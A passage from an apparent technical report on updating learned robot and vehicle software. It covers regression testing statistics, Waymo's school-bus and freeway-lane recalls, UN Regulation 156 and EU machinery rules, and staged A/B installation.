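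Some dangerous actions are also necessary. A gripper has to open, so the controller can't forbid a robot to let go of a knife. It could allow this only just above a surface, but the robot could still cut someone by moving the knife at a speed that would be harmless for an empty hand. A robot supporting a patient can cause an injury by doing nothing. Limits on movement also don't stop a robot from recording a family through its cameras. If a trigger made hundreds of delivery robots stop in the road at once, the controller would probably treat every stop as safe.

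More detailed rules could prevent some of this. Al Nahian and colleagues suggest checking a robot's plans against logical safety rules, though they haven't tested the idea against their own attack. But a rule about drain cleaner is useful only if the controller can recognise drain cleaner. It would need a camera and probably a neural network of its own to do that, and someone would then have to check that network for backdoors.

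## Testing whether an update has lost safe behaviour

A maker usually retrains a policy to fix a fault or make the robot faster. The same training can remove a safe behaviour that nobody meant to change, because all of a network's behaviours share the same weights. Suppose a packing arm slows down when a hand comes near, and the new training recordings come from a work area with no people in it. The recordings contain no examples of the arm slowing for a hand, so the retrained arm may stop doing it. If it does, it packs more boxes per hour and its average score rises.

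Two programs that each work properly can also cause a safety regression together. If one predicts what people will do and the other acts on those predictions, a change to the first can make the second behave differently. An update to Waymo's robotaxis had this effect in 2025.

### Counting what the new version has lost

To find regressions, a maker runs the old and new versions in the same situations and marks each run as a pass or a fail. The mark should depend on a safety rule, such as "the arm stays below 250 millimetres per second while a hand is within reach", and not on whether the box got packed. Here are invented results for 10,000 situations:

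| | New version passes | New version fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Old version passes** | 9,870 | 30 |
| **Old version fails** | 50 | 50 |

Suppose the old version fails 100 times in testing and the new one fails 80 times. The update is an improvement on average, but the new version fails in 30 situations that the old one handled safely. Machine-learning researchers call these negative flips. If all 30 involve a child reaching towards the gripper, the maker shouldn't release the update, even though it fails less often overall.

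Published results for robot policies are mostly averages, which only set limits on the share of cases that flipped from pass to fail after an update. That share can't be larger than the new version's failure rate or smaller than the drop in success rate. The final phone-packing policy in the 96-robot experiment failed in 1.7% of trials, so at most 1.7% of cases flipped. When Huang and colleagues retrained their backdoored policy on clean data, its normal success rate fell by five percentage points, so at least 5% of cases flipped if both tests used the same scenes. Retraining can clearly reduce a policy's skill, but how often it removes safe behaviour is much less certain, because these experiments scored only whether the robot did its task.

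Chance also produces flips. Suppose a policy passes a certain kind of scene 95% of the time. If the maker runs it twice in each of 1,000 such scenes, it will pass the first time and fail the second in about 48 of them (0.95 × 0.05 × 1,000). So the maker should first compare the old version with itself, then repeat every scene that flips.

### Four kinds of test before release

The cheapest test is replay, in which the maker feeds recorded sensor data to the new version and checks the commands it produces. This can cover thousands of hours of driving overnight, but the recorded data doesn't change in response to the new commands. If the new version would have turned left at the fourth second, the images from the fifth second onwards still show the view of a robot that went straight. Replay is therefore reliable only up to the first important difference between the new commands and the recorded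 ones, and only for situations that some robot has already recorded.

In simulation, the surroundings respond to what the robot does. A tester can make a simulated child run out from behind a bus a thousand times without endangering anyone. These tests can miss failures that depend on something the simulator gets wrong, such as how a cardboard box gives way under a gripper or how a driver reacts to a car that hesitates.

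Hardware trials include real friction, worn joints and delayed camera images. But they are slow, and testers have to use dummies in the most dangerous situations. The trials also tend to use a few well-maintained robots, while the fleet may include one with a loose camera.

In the last test, often called shadow mode, the new policy runs on working robots. It receives live sensor data and computes commands, but the robot obeys only the old policy. The maker collects the cases where the two disagree. This test covers the real variety of conditions across the whole fleet but, like replay, it doesn't show how the new policy handles the results of its own movements. If the old policy always keeps the robot a metre away from people, the new one will never be tested with a person 20 centimetres away. The test also covers only the conditions that occur while it runs, so a run in July would include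 very few school buses. The robot also needs enough spare computing power to run both policies without delaying the one in control.

None of these tests reliably finds a backdoor whose trigger the testers don't know, and some ordinary faults will appear only once a staged rollout begins. If a test finds a fault, the repaired policy is a new version, so the maker has to repeat the sequence from the start. The maker should also keep the scene in which the policy failed in the test set for every later release.

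### How many clean trials are enough

A policy with failure rate *p* gets through *n* independent trials without a failure with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that a clean run leaves plausible, the tester sets this probability to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

After *n* trials without a failure, a tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 trials without a failure. At two minutes per trial, one robot would need 1,000 hours, or about six weeks of continuous testing. A single failure raises the requirement to about 47,000 trials. Even with no failures, the 96-robot team's 120 trials would show only that the failure rate was below about 2.5%.

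The calculation assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. Suppose the 30,000 trials are 300 scenes repeated 100 times each, and the policy always does the same thing in the same scene. The tester then has only 300 independent trials, and the limit is 1%.

Comparing two versions is another calculation. Suppose the old version fails in 1% of trials and the new one in 2%. The number of trials each version needs is about

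*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.01 × 0.99 + 0.02 × 0.98) / (0.02 − 0.01)² ≈ 2,300.

The 1.96 limits false alarms in either direction to 5% when the versions are equally good. The 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the failure rate. The maker therefore needs about 4,600 trials in all.

### Getting by with fewer trials

The maker can use fewer test scenes by running both versions in the same ones, which is called a paired test. Only scenes where one version passes and the other fails help determine which is better. If the versions were equally good, each would be equally likely to fail in any of these scenes. The probability of the same version failing in all six of six such scenes would then be 2 × (½)⁶, or about 3%, which is below the 5% limit.

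How much this saves depends on whether the two versions fail in the same scenes. In each row below, the old version fails in 1% of scenes and the new one in 2%.

| Old version's failures | Only the new version fails | Only the old version fails | Scenes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The new version repeats all of them | 1% | 0% | About 790 |
| The new version repeats half | 1.5% | 0.5% | About 1,600 |
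| Unrelated to the new version's failures | 1.98% | 0.98% | About 2,300 |

A paired test assumes that both versions start from the same state. That is easy to arrange in a simulator but not on hardware, where nobody can drop a towel exactly the same way twice. The test also measures only the net difference, so 30 lost behaviours and 30 gained ones would cancel out, and the maker would still have to examine each of the 30 losses.

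Concentrating on hard cases can greatly reduce the number of scenes a tester needs. Suppose that one driving scene in 1,000 contains a stopped school bus, and that a new version wrongly drives past the bus in 2% of those scenes. This failure occurs in 1 of every 50,000 scenes overall. A tester who picked scenes at random would need about 150,000 for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, but would need only about 150 if they all contained a stopped school bus.

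This works only if somebody thought to test buses and the test buses resemble the ones on the street. A clean run in 300 scenes with one city's buses supports an upper limit of 1% on the failure rate in that city, but the limit may not hold in another city, where buses may have different lights. A maker that tests 200 kinds of scene separately, with a 5% false-alarm rate for each, should expect about ten false alarms even if nothing has changed, and about half of them will look like regressions.

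### Waymo's school-bus update

On 20 August 2025, Waymo began using a new driverless software release that changed how its cars predict what other road users intend to do. It had deployed the release widely by mid-September. The cars already had a feature for getting out of the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. With the new predictions, a car that had stopped for a school bus could calculate that it was blocking the bus and drive on while the bus's red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was out.

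Waymo gave this explanation in its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The feature was older, but by Waymo's account the August release introduced the fault, which makes it a safety regression in a genuine release.

The case became public through a video from Atlanta. On 22 September, a driverless Waymo car stopped for a school bus, then drove around the front of the bus, close to students who were getting off, and continued along its other side. NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation on 17 October (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). It knew of only this incident, but judged that earlier ones were very likely because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week.

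Waymo's engineers had noticed that their cars were passing school buses more often, and found the cause in October. On 30 October a company safety committee decided to send out a fix without waiting for the next regular release. Waymo installed it in stages between 5 and 17 November. On 10 December it filed the recall, which covered 3,067 vehicles and required no further work on them. Waymo told NHTSA that it knew of 12 related traffic citations and no collisions.

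Replay or shadow mode should be good at finding this kind of fault. While the old version keeps the car still, the recording remains valid until the new version commands the car to move, and that command is the fault. The test would still need to include enough encounters with buses. If the August release went wrong in one bus encounter in 1,000 (an invented rate), a test on 500 recorded encounters would have had a 61% chance of missing the fault. Waymo's filing doesn't describe the tests that the release passed.

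### Incidents after the fix

The school district in Austin, Texas, had been counting violations with cameras on its buses. Waymo wrote to the district on 5 November that software updates were in place, but the district told the company in a letter of 20 November that five violations had happened since then, according to Quartz's *Waymo has a school bus problem*. These five are weak evidence against the fix, because the rollout only began on 5 November and some of the cars may not have had it yet. FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times* reports that the district's count starts in the first week of classes in August. Most cars didn't have the August release yet, so some of the early violations may have had another cause.

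On 24 November Tanya Topka of NHTSA asked Waymo about the fix and the district's request to stop driving at pick-up and drop-off times. Her email, *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), cites 19 incidents. Waymo replied publicly in December that it believed its fixes were sufficient and that it would not suspend service, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

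School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports that the district's total had reached 24 by mid-January, which suggests five more violations in the eight weeks after the letter. The district had put the earlier rate at 1.5 a week. If schools were open for five of those eight weeks, an unchanged rate would have produced seven or eight violations on average, and chance alone would produce five or fewer about 24% of the time. The Austin figures therefore show that the violations hadn't stopped, but not whether the fix had made them rarer.

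At least one of the later incidents had a different immediate cause. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and asked a remote assistance worker in Michigan, "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. There was no crash. The US National Transportation Safety Board gives this preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). A test of the driving software alone could miss such a failure, because the wrong answer came from a person.

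NHTSA opened a recall query, RQ26006, covering 2,895 vehicles on 6 November 2026. The agency said that most of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025, the date Waymo said it finished installing the fix. The query will assess whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

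The fix could have worked even though most of the incidents came after it, because the cars spent about two months on the road with the fault and almost a year with the fix. Suppose there were 20 incidents in those two months and 30 in the nine school months that followed. Then 60% would have come after the fix, but the monthly rate would have fallen from 10 to about 3. The real numbers are not public, and Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) notes that NHTSA marked the total as confidential.

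Waymo says it has greatly improved how its cars behave around school buses and has received no citations since March 2026. Its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, told a Senate hearing that the cars safely handle thousands of school-bus encounters every week, CBS News reported. If "thousands" means 3,000, and schools were open for 20 weeks between March and November, that makes 60,000 encounters. With no failures, the failure rate would be below 1 in 20,000. But a citation requires a camera or a police officer. If only one violation in ten led to a citation, the rate could be as high as 1 in 2,000, or one or two violations a week across the fleet.

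### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo's freeway recalls of 2026 show a different weakness in testing. In April, six of its cars drove past ramp-closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made changes, but on 18 May seven cars drove between cones into closed lanes near San Francisco. It restricted freeway driving again and recalled 3,871 vehicles. It resumed freeway trips on 25 June and finished installing new software on 29 June, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026).

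The problem came back in the autumn, when Waymo counted eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November. On 6 November it updated its software to keep cars away from closed lanes (Wilkins, 2026, *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*). Three days later, three more cars entered lanes closed for construction. California barred Waymo from the state's freeways, and the company stopped freeway driving nationwide. On 19 November it filed a second recall, covering 4,488 vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in the autumn incidents and was still working on a remedy (Claims Journal, 2026, *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control*).

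Waymo traced the school-bus fault to one release, but the first freeway recall covers software going back to March 2022. If the old and new versions both drive into closed lanes, comparing them shows no regression. A maker therefore also needs fixed limits that every version must meet, such as no entries into closed lanes in 3,000 simulated closures.

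## Deciding whether an update needs new approval

After testing an update, a maker must determine whether it may release it without further approval. In many countries, a regulator has already approved the vehicle model based on tests of particular software, which is called type approval. An update may leave that approval valid, or the maker may need an extension or a new approval before releasing it. The maker usually judges this first, so a regulator may never see an update that the maker has wrongly classed as minor.

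### A certificate for the maker's processes

UN Regulation No. 156 is the main international rule on vehicle software updates. It took effect in January 2021, and the EU published it in its Official Journal that March. The Spanish edition, *Reglamento n.o 156 de las Naciones Unidas* (2021), is credited to the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), which hosts the World Forum where governments agree on vehicle rules. The regulation covers cars, vans, lorries, buses, trailers and farm vehicles that can take software updates. *UN Regulation No. 156* (2026), from GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules, lists 61 parties. The US and China have not joined the 1958 agreement behind the regulation.

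In the EU, the rule has applied since July 2022 to new models whose makers update approved features after registration, and since July 2024 to new models generally, according to *Cyber Security and Software Updating* from the VCA, the UK's approval authority. Since July 2026 it has also covered new complete vehicles of older models if their makers send such updates.

Before a maker can get a vehicle approved under the regulation, it needs a certificate for its software update management system (SUMS), the processes by which it prepares, records and delivers updates. An approval authority, or a testing body working for it, examines these processes and issues a certificate that lasts up to three years. The authority also tests a sample vehicle to see whether the maker has done what its documents describe. It can check the processes again at any time and withdraw the certificate. The maker has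 to report changes that affect the certificate. If the certificate expires, vehicle models that are already approved stay approved.

The certificate therefore covers how the maker handles updates in general, and no authority has to examine each one. VCA describes the work as an audit that uses both interviews and documents, and names ISO 24089 as the closest standard. ISO 24089 sets out how to organise update work, including the company's procedures and servers, the update package and the campaign that delivers it. A maker that follows the standard will probably find the audit easier, but still needs the certificate.

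### The impact assessment

For every update, the maker has to make three assessments and record the results:

1. Will the update affect a type-approved system, such as the brakes or steering? The maker checks whether it changes any parameter that defines the system or that counted towards its approval.
2. Will it add, alter or switch on a function that was absent or off when the vehicle got its approval, or change anything else that legislation defines? The maker considers whether the approval documents need new entries and whether the old test results still cover the vehicle.
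3. Will it affect any other system that the vehicle needs for safe operation, or change what the vehicle could do when its owner registered it?

If the update affects an approval, the maker applies for an extension or a new approval. The authority may accept that the changed vehicle still complies or ask for a further test report. If an effect appears only in the third assessment, the maker normally has to record it but does not have to submit an application.

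The third assessment matters because an update to one system can cause harm in another, as when a Jeep infotainment update cut drive power. The regulation also requires a process for finding dependencies between systems, but a maker can have that process and still miss one.

The assessments were easier to apply before vehicles used learned software. Suppose an authority approved a van's emergency braking after 30 test runs with a pedestrian dummy, and the maker then retrains the network that recognises pedestrians. The brakes, camera and declared speed range are unchanged, so the maker might answer "no" to the first question. But all 30 results came from the network's old weights. On a strict reading, those results no longer apply to the van, and every retraining would need a new test report. On a looser reading, the maker can repeat the 30 runs itself and conclude that the approval still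 holds.

The wording of the regulation seems to allow both readings. The strict reading is safer but gives less protection than it appears to, because 30 clean runs show only that the failure rate is below about 10%. To catch safety regressions, an authority would also need results from paired tests of the old and new weights. GlobalAutoRegs (2025) lists a more modest proposal that test reports identify the software on the test vehicle, which would at least make clear which weights passed.

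### The record of each update

The maker has to keep a file on each update. It covers the update's purpose, the systems it may affect, which of them have type approval, and whether the update changes their compliance. The file also describes the approved systems before and after the update, lists the target vehicles, and includes confirmation that their last known hardware and software are compatible with the update. The maker must confirm that the update passed verification and validation, and that installation will be safe and secure.

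One entry records whether the maker sought approval. An auditor should probably start with the updates for which the maker didn't, and compare that decision with the list of affected systems. The authority can ask for these files, but the regulation doesn't require the maker to send every file in advance. A wrong decision could go unnoticed until the next audit, and by then the fleet might have been running the update for two years.

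### Whether weights count as software

The definition of software in Regulation No. 156 appears to include neural network weights, although the regulation doesn't mention neural networks. It defines software as the part of an electronic control system that consists of digital data and instructions. Weights stored in a vehicle's computer are digital data, even though they contain no instructions that a programmer wrote. The definition of an update also includes changes to configuration parameters, which would cover action scaling and similar settings. A maker therefore can't avoid the impact assessment by saying that it changed no code.

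A policy that runs on a cloud server is a harder case. The regulation defines carrying out an update as installing and activating something the vehicle has downloaded. In a set-up like the 96-robot experiment, the vehicle would download nothing when the maker changed the weights. An authority might decide that the server is part of the vehicle's control system, but the definitions don't settle this, and a maker could argue the opposite.

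### When the RXSWIN changes

An RXSWIN identifies the approved software of a vehicle system under one UN regulation. The X stands for the regulation's number, so RX79SWIN refers to steering software under Regulation No. 79. The maker has to change the number if a software change leads to an extension or a new approval, and may otherwise leave it alone. Here are three invented updates to a van:

| Update | Effect on steering approval | RX79SWIN | Maker's register |
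|---|---|---|---|
| New map colours on the dashboard | None | Stays the same | No new steering entry |
| Retrained lane-keeping weights that the maker judges to be within the approval | None | Stays the same | New version and hash under the same number |
| Lane keeping at higher speeds than before | Extension | Changes | New number, with the version and hash of all relevant software |

Two vans with the same RXSWIN can therefore steer using different model weights. To tell them apart, an inspector needs the manufacturer's register, which lists the software versions and hashes for each RXSWIN before and after every update.

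Inspectors can read the number through the van's diagnostic port. If the maker doesn't store RXSWINs on the vehicle, it has to make the software versions readable through the same port and declare to the authority which approvals they belong to.

Either way, the inspector relies on what the vehicle reports about itself. An attacker who controls the steering computer could make it show the approved number while it runs other software. The regulation requires makers to protect the number against unauthorised changes and to provide a way of checking it against the installed software, but it doesn't require cryptographic proof of what the computer has loaded. A matching number is therefore good evidence that no one made a clerical mistake, such as a workshop installing the wrong version, but it doesn't reliably rule out tampering by a competent attacker.

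### "Reasonably prevent"

The maker must show that it protects updates from manipulation before installation, protects the delivery system, and has appropriate ways of checking the software. The vehicle must protect the authenticity and integrity of the updates it receives. But these protections need only "reasonably prevent" compromise, and the regulation doesn't specify a signature scheme, a number of keys or a test of resistance to attack.

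This vagueness lets a maker replace P-256 signatures after the warnings of December 2026 without waiting for governments to amend a treaty rule. But one auditor may accept a single signing key on a connected server while another insists on three of five offline keys, and both can say they applied the regulation. A certificate issued in January 2025 could also run until January 2028, although its auditors worked before those warnings. The authority can review the certificate early, and it should do so if the maker has P-256 keys in its vehicles.

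Wireless updates have extra rules. The vehicle must have enough power to finish the installation and to recover if it fails. After a failed or interrupted update, the vehicle must be able to restore the previous version or enter a safe state. If installation could make driving dangerous, the maker must ensure that nobody can drive the vehicle until installation ends. If an update needs skilled work, such as recalibrating a sensor, it may proceed only when someone with that skill is present or in control.

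The recovery rule doesn't cover an update that installs correctly but then makes the vehicle drive badly. The Jeep update may have complied with the rule, since owners' problems started after the installation had apparently succeeded.

The maker must also be able to tell the vehicle's user what an update is for, what it changes, how long it takes and whether it succeeded. The regulation doesn't give the user a right to refuse the update. Its definition of a user includes employees of a fleet manager or of the maker, so a maker that operates its own robotaxis could satisfy the rule by informing its own staff.

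### The 2025 amendments

In November 2025 the World Forum adopted the 01 series of amendments to the regulation. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* records 42 votes in favour and none against. The amendments mainly concern RXSWINs. According to a later working-group paper summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, a maker that updates registered vehicles needs an RXSWIN for every approval it assesses in the process, except for systems for which it plans no software updates.

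The final text followed a stricter draft. In April 2024, GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* (2024) recorded a proposal to make RXSWINs mandatory and let countries stop registering new vehicles without them by 2028. That date comes from the draft, so makers should check the adopted version before planning around it.

The 01 series probably took effect on 4 June 2026. UN amendments enter into force unless enough parties object within six months (European Commission, 2025), and GlobalAutoRegs lists 4 June as the date for a seat-belt amendment adopted at the same session. The UN's treaty office also published a notice, *Amendements au Règlement de l'ONU n° 156* (United Nations, 2026). Each party can then bring the amendment into its own law, which the EU does by publishing it in the Official Journal.

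Makers may have to change their SUMS as well as their labels, so a proposal described in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* (2025) would have certificates state which series they cover. New guidance sent to the World Forum in June 2026 advises makers on how to show compliance through documents, presentations and audits, and refers them to ISO 24089, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* (2026). The guidance isn't binding, so an authority can accept other evidence.

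Some of the remaining problems were already known in 2021, when slides by Zastrow (2021), of the carmaker Stellantis, listed the need to harmonise national laws so that makers could send approval-relevant updates to registered vehicles. Type-approval law covers a vehicle model, while registration law covers each individual car. By 2026 governments were still working out how to number approvals for updates. They were also discussing text that would let a maker extend an approval after production of the model has stopped, and hold separate approvals for new and registered vehicles without repeating tests (GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists the papers).

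The rules for individual systems also need their own RXSWIN provisions. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposed changes to GRVA/2026/27* shows that these were still under discussion for braking, steering and other regulations in September 2026. The carmakers' association OICA had already doubted that adding them to every regulation was worthwhile, and GlobalAutoRegs reports that OICA was worried about circular references between regulations.

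Germany raised a more serious problem. One authority had certified a maker's SUMS and another had approved the vehicle, which Germany said made assessment and enforcement harder. In May 2026 five countries, including Germany and the UK, proposed that the same authority issue both documents (GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R155 and R156* (2026)). The UK had earlier pointed out that this would burden makers that use several authorities, because a management system covers the whole company. Germany's concern seems weightier, because an authority that approves a braking update without having audited the maker has to trust another authority's view of how honestly that maker does its impact assessments.

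### China and the United States

China's own mandatory standard, GB 44496-2024, has applied to new vehicle models since 1 January 2026. Like the UN regulation, it covers both the maker's management system and the vehicle's update functions. The larger difference is in the filing rules around the standard, which require a maker to file its planned wireless updates with both the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, which controls permission to sell vehicles, and the State Administration for Market Regulation, which oversees recalls.

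The ministry's requirements depend on what the update changes. If the vehicle's declared technical parameters stay the same, the maker can go ahead after filing. If the update changes parameters for safety, emissions, energy use or theft protection, the maker must first show that the vehicle still meets the requirements for them. Updates that concern higher levels of automated driving need the ministry's approval. If the update repairs a defect, the market regulator treats it as a recall.

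This gives Chinese officials a list of updates that includes the minor ones, which Regulation No. 156 doesn't give European officials. An official could notice that a maker has filed six "minor" braking updates in two months and ask why. But the maker writes the description of the update in each filing, so a safety regression that the maker hasn't noticed won't appear there.

In the US, vehicle makers certify that their own vehicles meet the federal safety standards. No federal agency approves a model before sale, but NHTSA can investigate afterwards. A maker that finds a safety defect has to report it to NHTSA within five working days and repair it for free. Makers also may not knowingly disable equipment that a safety standard requires, which limits what they can change by update in cars already sold.

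Repairing a safety defect wirelessly still counts as a recall. NHTSA told Tesla this in October 2021, after Tesla had sent out an update that helped its cars detect emergency lights but had not filed a recall. A manufacturer can make the repair before filing the recall. Waymo finished installing its school-bus fix 23 days before it filed the recall, and it did not need permission for the fix or for the August release that had caused the fault.

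### Robots that are not road vehicles

None of these vehicle rules covers a humanoid in a warehouse. In the EU it counts as machinery, and the maker of most machinery assesses its own product, signs a declaration and attaches the CE mark. In December 2026 the law in force is still the Machinery Directive of 2006, which doesn't define a substantial modification. The new Machinery Regulation, 2023/1230, is due to replace it on 20 January 2027, and under its definition a change is substantial only if all of these are true:

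- Someone makes the change, physically or digitally, after the machine has gone on sale or into use.
- The manufacturer did not foresee or plan it.
- It creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk.
- The machine therefore needs new guards or protective devices that involve changing its safety control system, or extra measures to keep it stable or strong enough.

Whoever makes such a change takes on the manufacturer's legal duties for the machine or the affected part, including a new conformity assessment. A warehouse company could take on these duties by training its own weights and loading them onto a robot it bought.

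The last condition makes the definition narrow. If new weights make a humanoid carry boxes too fast for the existing safety controller to stop it in time, the controller has to change, so the update is a substantial modification if nobody planned it. If new weights instead make the robot drop one box in 200 rather than one in 2,000, the risk of foot injuries rises tenfold, but the robot needs better weights, not guards or strengthening. On a literal reading, this update isn't a substantial modification. The maker would still have to deal with a dangerous product under its general duties, but probably after somebody had noticed the robot dropping more boxes.

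The new regulation also requires a maker's risk assessment to include hazards that could arise as the machine's behaviour evolves in the way the maker intends. Control systems must log which versions of safety software are uploaded after sale and keep those records for five years. If machine learning with self-evolving behaviour performs a safety function, such as deciding when to stop for a person, an independent body must assess that system. It isn't clear whether a system whose weights stay fixed between updates counts as self-evolving. Makers can avoid this question by leaving safety functions to a simple, separate controller, which is another reason to have one.

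The EU's AI Act defines a "substantial" change differently. A change to a high-risk AI system is substantial if the initial conformity assessment didn't provide for it and it either affects compliance with the Act or alters the system's intended purpose. The change doesn't have to require a new guard. An AI system in a machine is generally high-risk if it is a safety component and the machine needs third-party assessment, so these rules may not cover a humanoid's ordinary movement policy.

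The Act's high-risk rules for AI in products don't apply yet. They were originally due to start on 2 August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as 2 August 2028. Lawmakers also discussed leaving machinery mainly to the Machinery Regulation. A maker planning robot updates beyond 2027 needs to check the current text of both laws.

### Changes approved in advance

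Both EU laws exempt some changes that the maker has planned from a new assessment, though on different terms. Under the AI Act, the provider must settle the changes at the initial assessment and describe them in the technical documentation, along with how it will keep the system compliant. The Machinery Regulation exempts changes that the manufacturer foresaw or planned, but doesn't say how detailed the plan must be. Under both laws, the updated machine must still meet the safety requirements.

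US medical-device law has a more developed version of this approach. A maker can ask the Food and Drug Administration to authorise a "predetermined change control plan" together with its device. The plan describes the intended changes, how the maker will develop and test them, and their expected benefits and risks. Once the plan is authorised, the maker can release updates that stay within it without a new application.

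For a warehouse robot, such a plan might allow monthly retraining on new box shapes. The robot's top speed, maximum load and safety controller would have to stay the same. Each new version would have to complete 30,000 independent trials without hitting a person-sized dummy, and testers would have to examine every scene involving people that the old version passed and the new one failed. An update that didn't meet all of these conditions would fall outside the plan.

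A plan that only promises to "improve performance through retraining" would exempt almost any update from new approval, and an assessor should refuse it. A detailed plan is the most promising way to regulate fleets that learn while they work. The assessor can approve in advance the limits for all the checkpoints and an automatic test that each must pass. It is an open question whether any affordable automatic test is good enough for robots that work close to people.

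### One update to a van and a humanoid

Suppose a company sells a delivery van and a warehouse humanoid in the EU, and both use the same neural network to recognise people in camera images. The company sends new weights to both. The new weights are better at finding people partly hidden by boxes, but in tests they miss crouching people slightly more often than the old ones did.

In the van, which has a human driver, the network triggers the automatic emergency brake, which has type approval under UN Regulation No. 152. In the humanoid, the network helps the policy plan movements, and a separate safety controller with a laser scanner stops the robot when anyone comes too close.

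| | Delivery van | Warehouse humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Do the new weights affect the braking approval? | Is this an unplanned change that adds risk and calls for new protective measures? |
| Likely decision | Apply for an extension | No new assessment, if retraining was planned and the safety controller still works for crouching people |
| Main evidence | Repeated braking tests, paired tests with crouching dummies, SUMS records | Revised risk assessment, the same paired tests, stopping tests with the laser scanner |
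| Approver | The authority that approved the brakes | The maker |
| Identifier | New RX152SWIN | Version number in the release manifest |

Because the company has found a safety regression, it shouldn't release these weights to either machine yet, whatever the law requires. It should first retrain the network on more examples of crouching people. But the law treats the two decisions very differently. If the company is careless, the van's approval authority can ask about crouching pedestrians before the update is released. In the warehouse, the next people who could ask are the employer, which has its own duty to assess work equipment, and the workers.

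Small design changes would alter the table. If the humanoid had no laser scanner and relied on the network to decide when to stop, the network would perform a safety function, and from January 2027 an independent body might have to assess it. If the van drove itself, the company would also have to consider the UN's rules on automated driving, numbered Regulation No. 185 in the 2026 drafts listed by GlobalAutoRegs.

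In the US the company could send the weights to both machines without prior approval. If the van then failed to brake for crouching pedestrians, the company might have to report a defect and recall the van. NHTSA has no authority over a warehouse robot, and the main legal protection there would be the employer's general duty to keep its workplace safe.

### Approval before release, or faster fixes

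The argument for requiring approval before release is that an update can endanger people who can't decline it, such as pedestrians near a van. The maker's managers may have promised the new feature for this quarter, but an outside reviewer has no such deadline and can ask for a test that the maker skipped. Any faults found at this stage can also be fixed before they reach customers' machines.

Makers object that a review also holds up repairs. Suppose a known fault causes two incidents a week across a fleet and a review of the fix takes four weeks. The wait costs eight incidents. Suppose also that one fix in 20 introduces a new fault, which would cause five incidents a week for eight weeks before anyone corrected it, and that the reviewer would catch half of these bad fixes. On average, the review then prevents

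0.05 × 0.5 × 40 = 1 incident.

With these invented numbers, reviewing the fix before releasing it does far more harm than good. If the review took two days, the delay would lead to only about 0.6 incidents, and the review would be worth doing. For an update that only adds a feature, even the four-week review is worthwhile, because customers just wait a few weeks for the feature and nobody gets hurt.

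Regulators could therefore require approval before an update that adds a capability or raises a limit, but let a repair go out at once, with a filing on the same day and a review afterwards. Regulation No. 156 has no separate route for urgent repairs, though an authority that accepts a change without further tests can act quickly.

The weak point is that makers would decide which updates to call repairs. They often combine repairs and new features in one release, and when they retrain a network, they can't separate the fix from the other changes. A repair may also fail. NHTSA is still examining whether Waymo's school-bus fix was adequate.

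The faster route should therefore be open only to updates that restrict what a machine does, such as a lower speed limit or switching off a faulty feature. Reviewers can check such a change quickly, and the maker could get it approved before it is needed. Somebody still has to consider where the restriction will take effect, because slowing down almost certainly makes a warehouse arm safer but could be dangerous for a van that suddenly drops to 20 kilometres an hour on a motorway.

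## Installing in stages, rolling back and recovering

Once a maker is free to release an update, each robot has to install it without hurting anyone or becoming unable to run. The maker also has to choose which robots get it first and plan how to roll back a bad version.

### Installing on one robot

Many Android phones have two storage areas, called slots, that can each hold a complete system. The phone runs from one while it writes an update to the other. The Android Open Source Project's *A/B (seamless) system updates* sets out the procedure, which would suit a robot with a few additions. Suppose the imaginary arm is running version 41 from slot A when version 42 arrives:

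1. **Check the conditions.** The arm has parked and put down its load, and nobody is within reach. It has enough power to finish the installation and to undo it.
2. **Write.** The installer marks slot A as working and slot B as unusable, then writes version 42 to slot B.
3. **Verify.** It reads back everything in slot B and compares the hashes with the signed list, which catches a failing storage chip as well as tampering.
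4. **Restart.** It tells the boot code to try slot B next.
5. **Self-test.** Version 42 starts, and the arm checks itself before doing any work.
6. **Commit or return.** If the arm passes, it marks slot B as successful. If it fails, or doesn't start after a few attempts, the boot code goes back to slot A.

If the power fails during the update, the arm still has a version it can start. During the second and third steps, that is version 41, because slot B is still marked as unusable. An arm could write and verify the update while it works, as phones do, if this doesn't delay its control program. It would then have to check the conditions again just before restarting.

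A new version can also start properly and then freeze. Baggiani and Köhl (2026), in *Industrial IoT Security*, list watchdogs among the safeguards for industrial devices. A watchdog is a timer that restarts the device if the software stops resetting the timer.

On a phone, a slot counts as successful if it can start, run and update itself. Android marks the current slot as successful even if the screen keeps crashing, because the next update may fix the crashes. A robot should meet a higher standard before it moves near people. The arm could first run Tai's check of the scaling values, which needs no movement. It could then turn each joint slowly through a few degrees, look for a marker with its cameras and measure how long it takes to stop. The safety controller should check the results, because a faulty new version might wrongly report that it passed.

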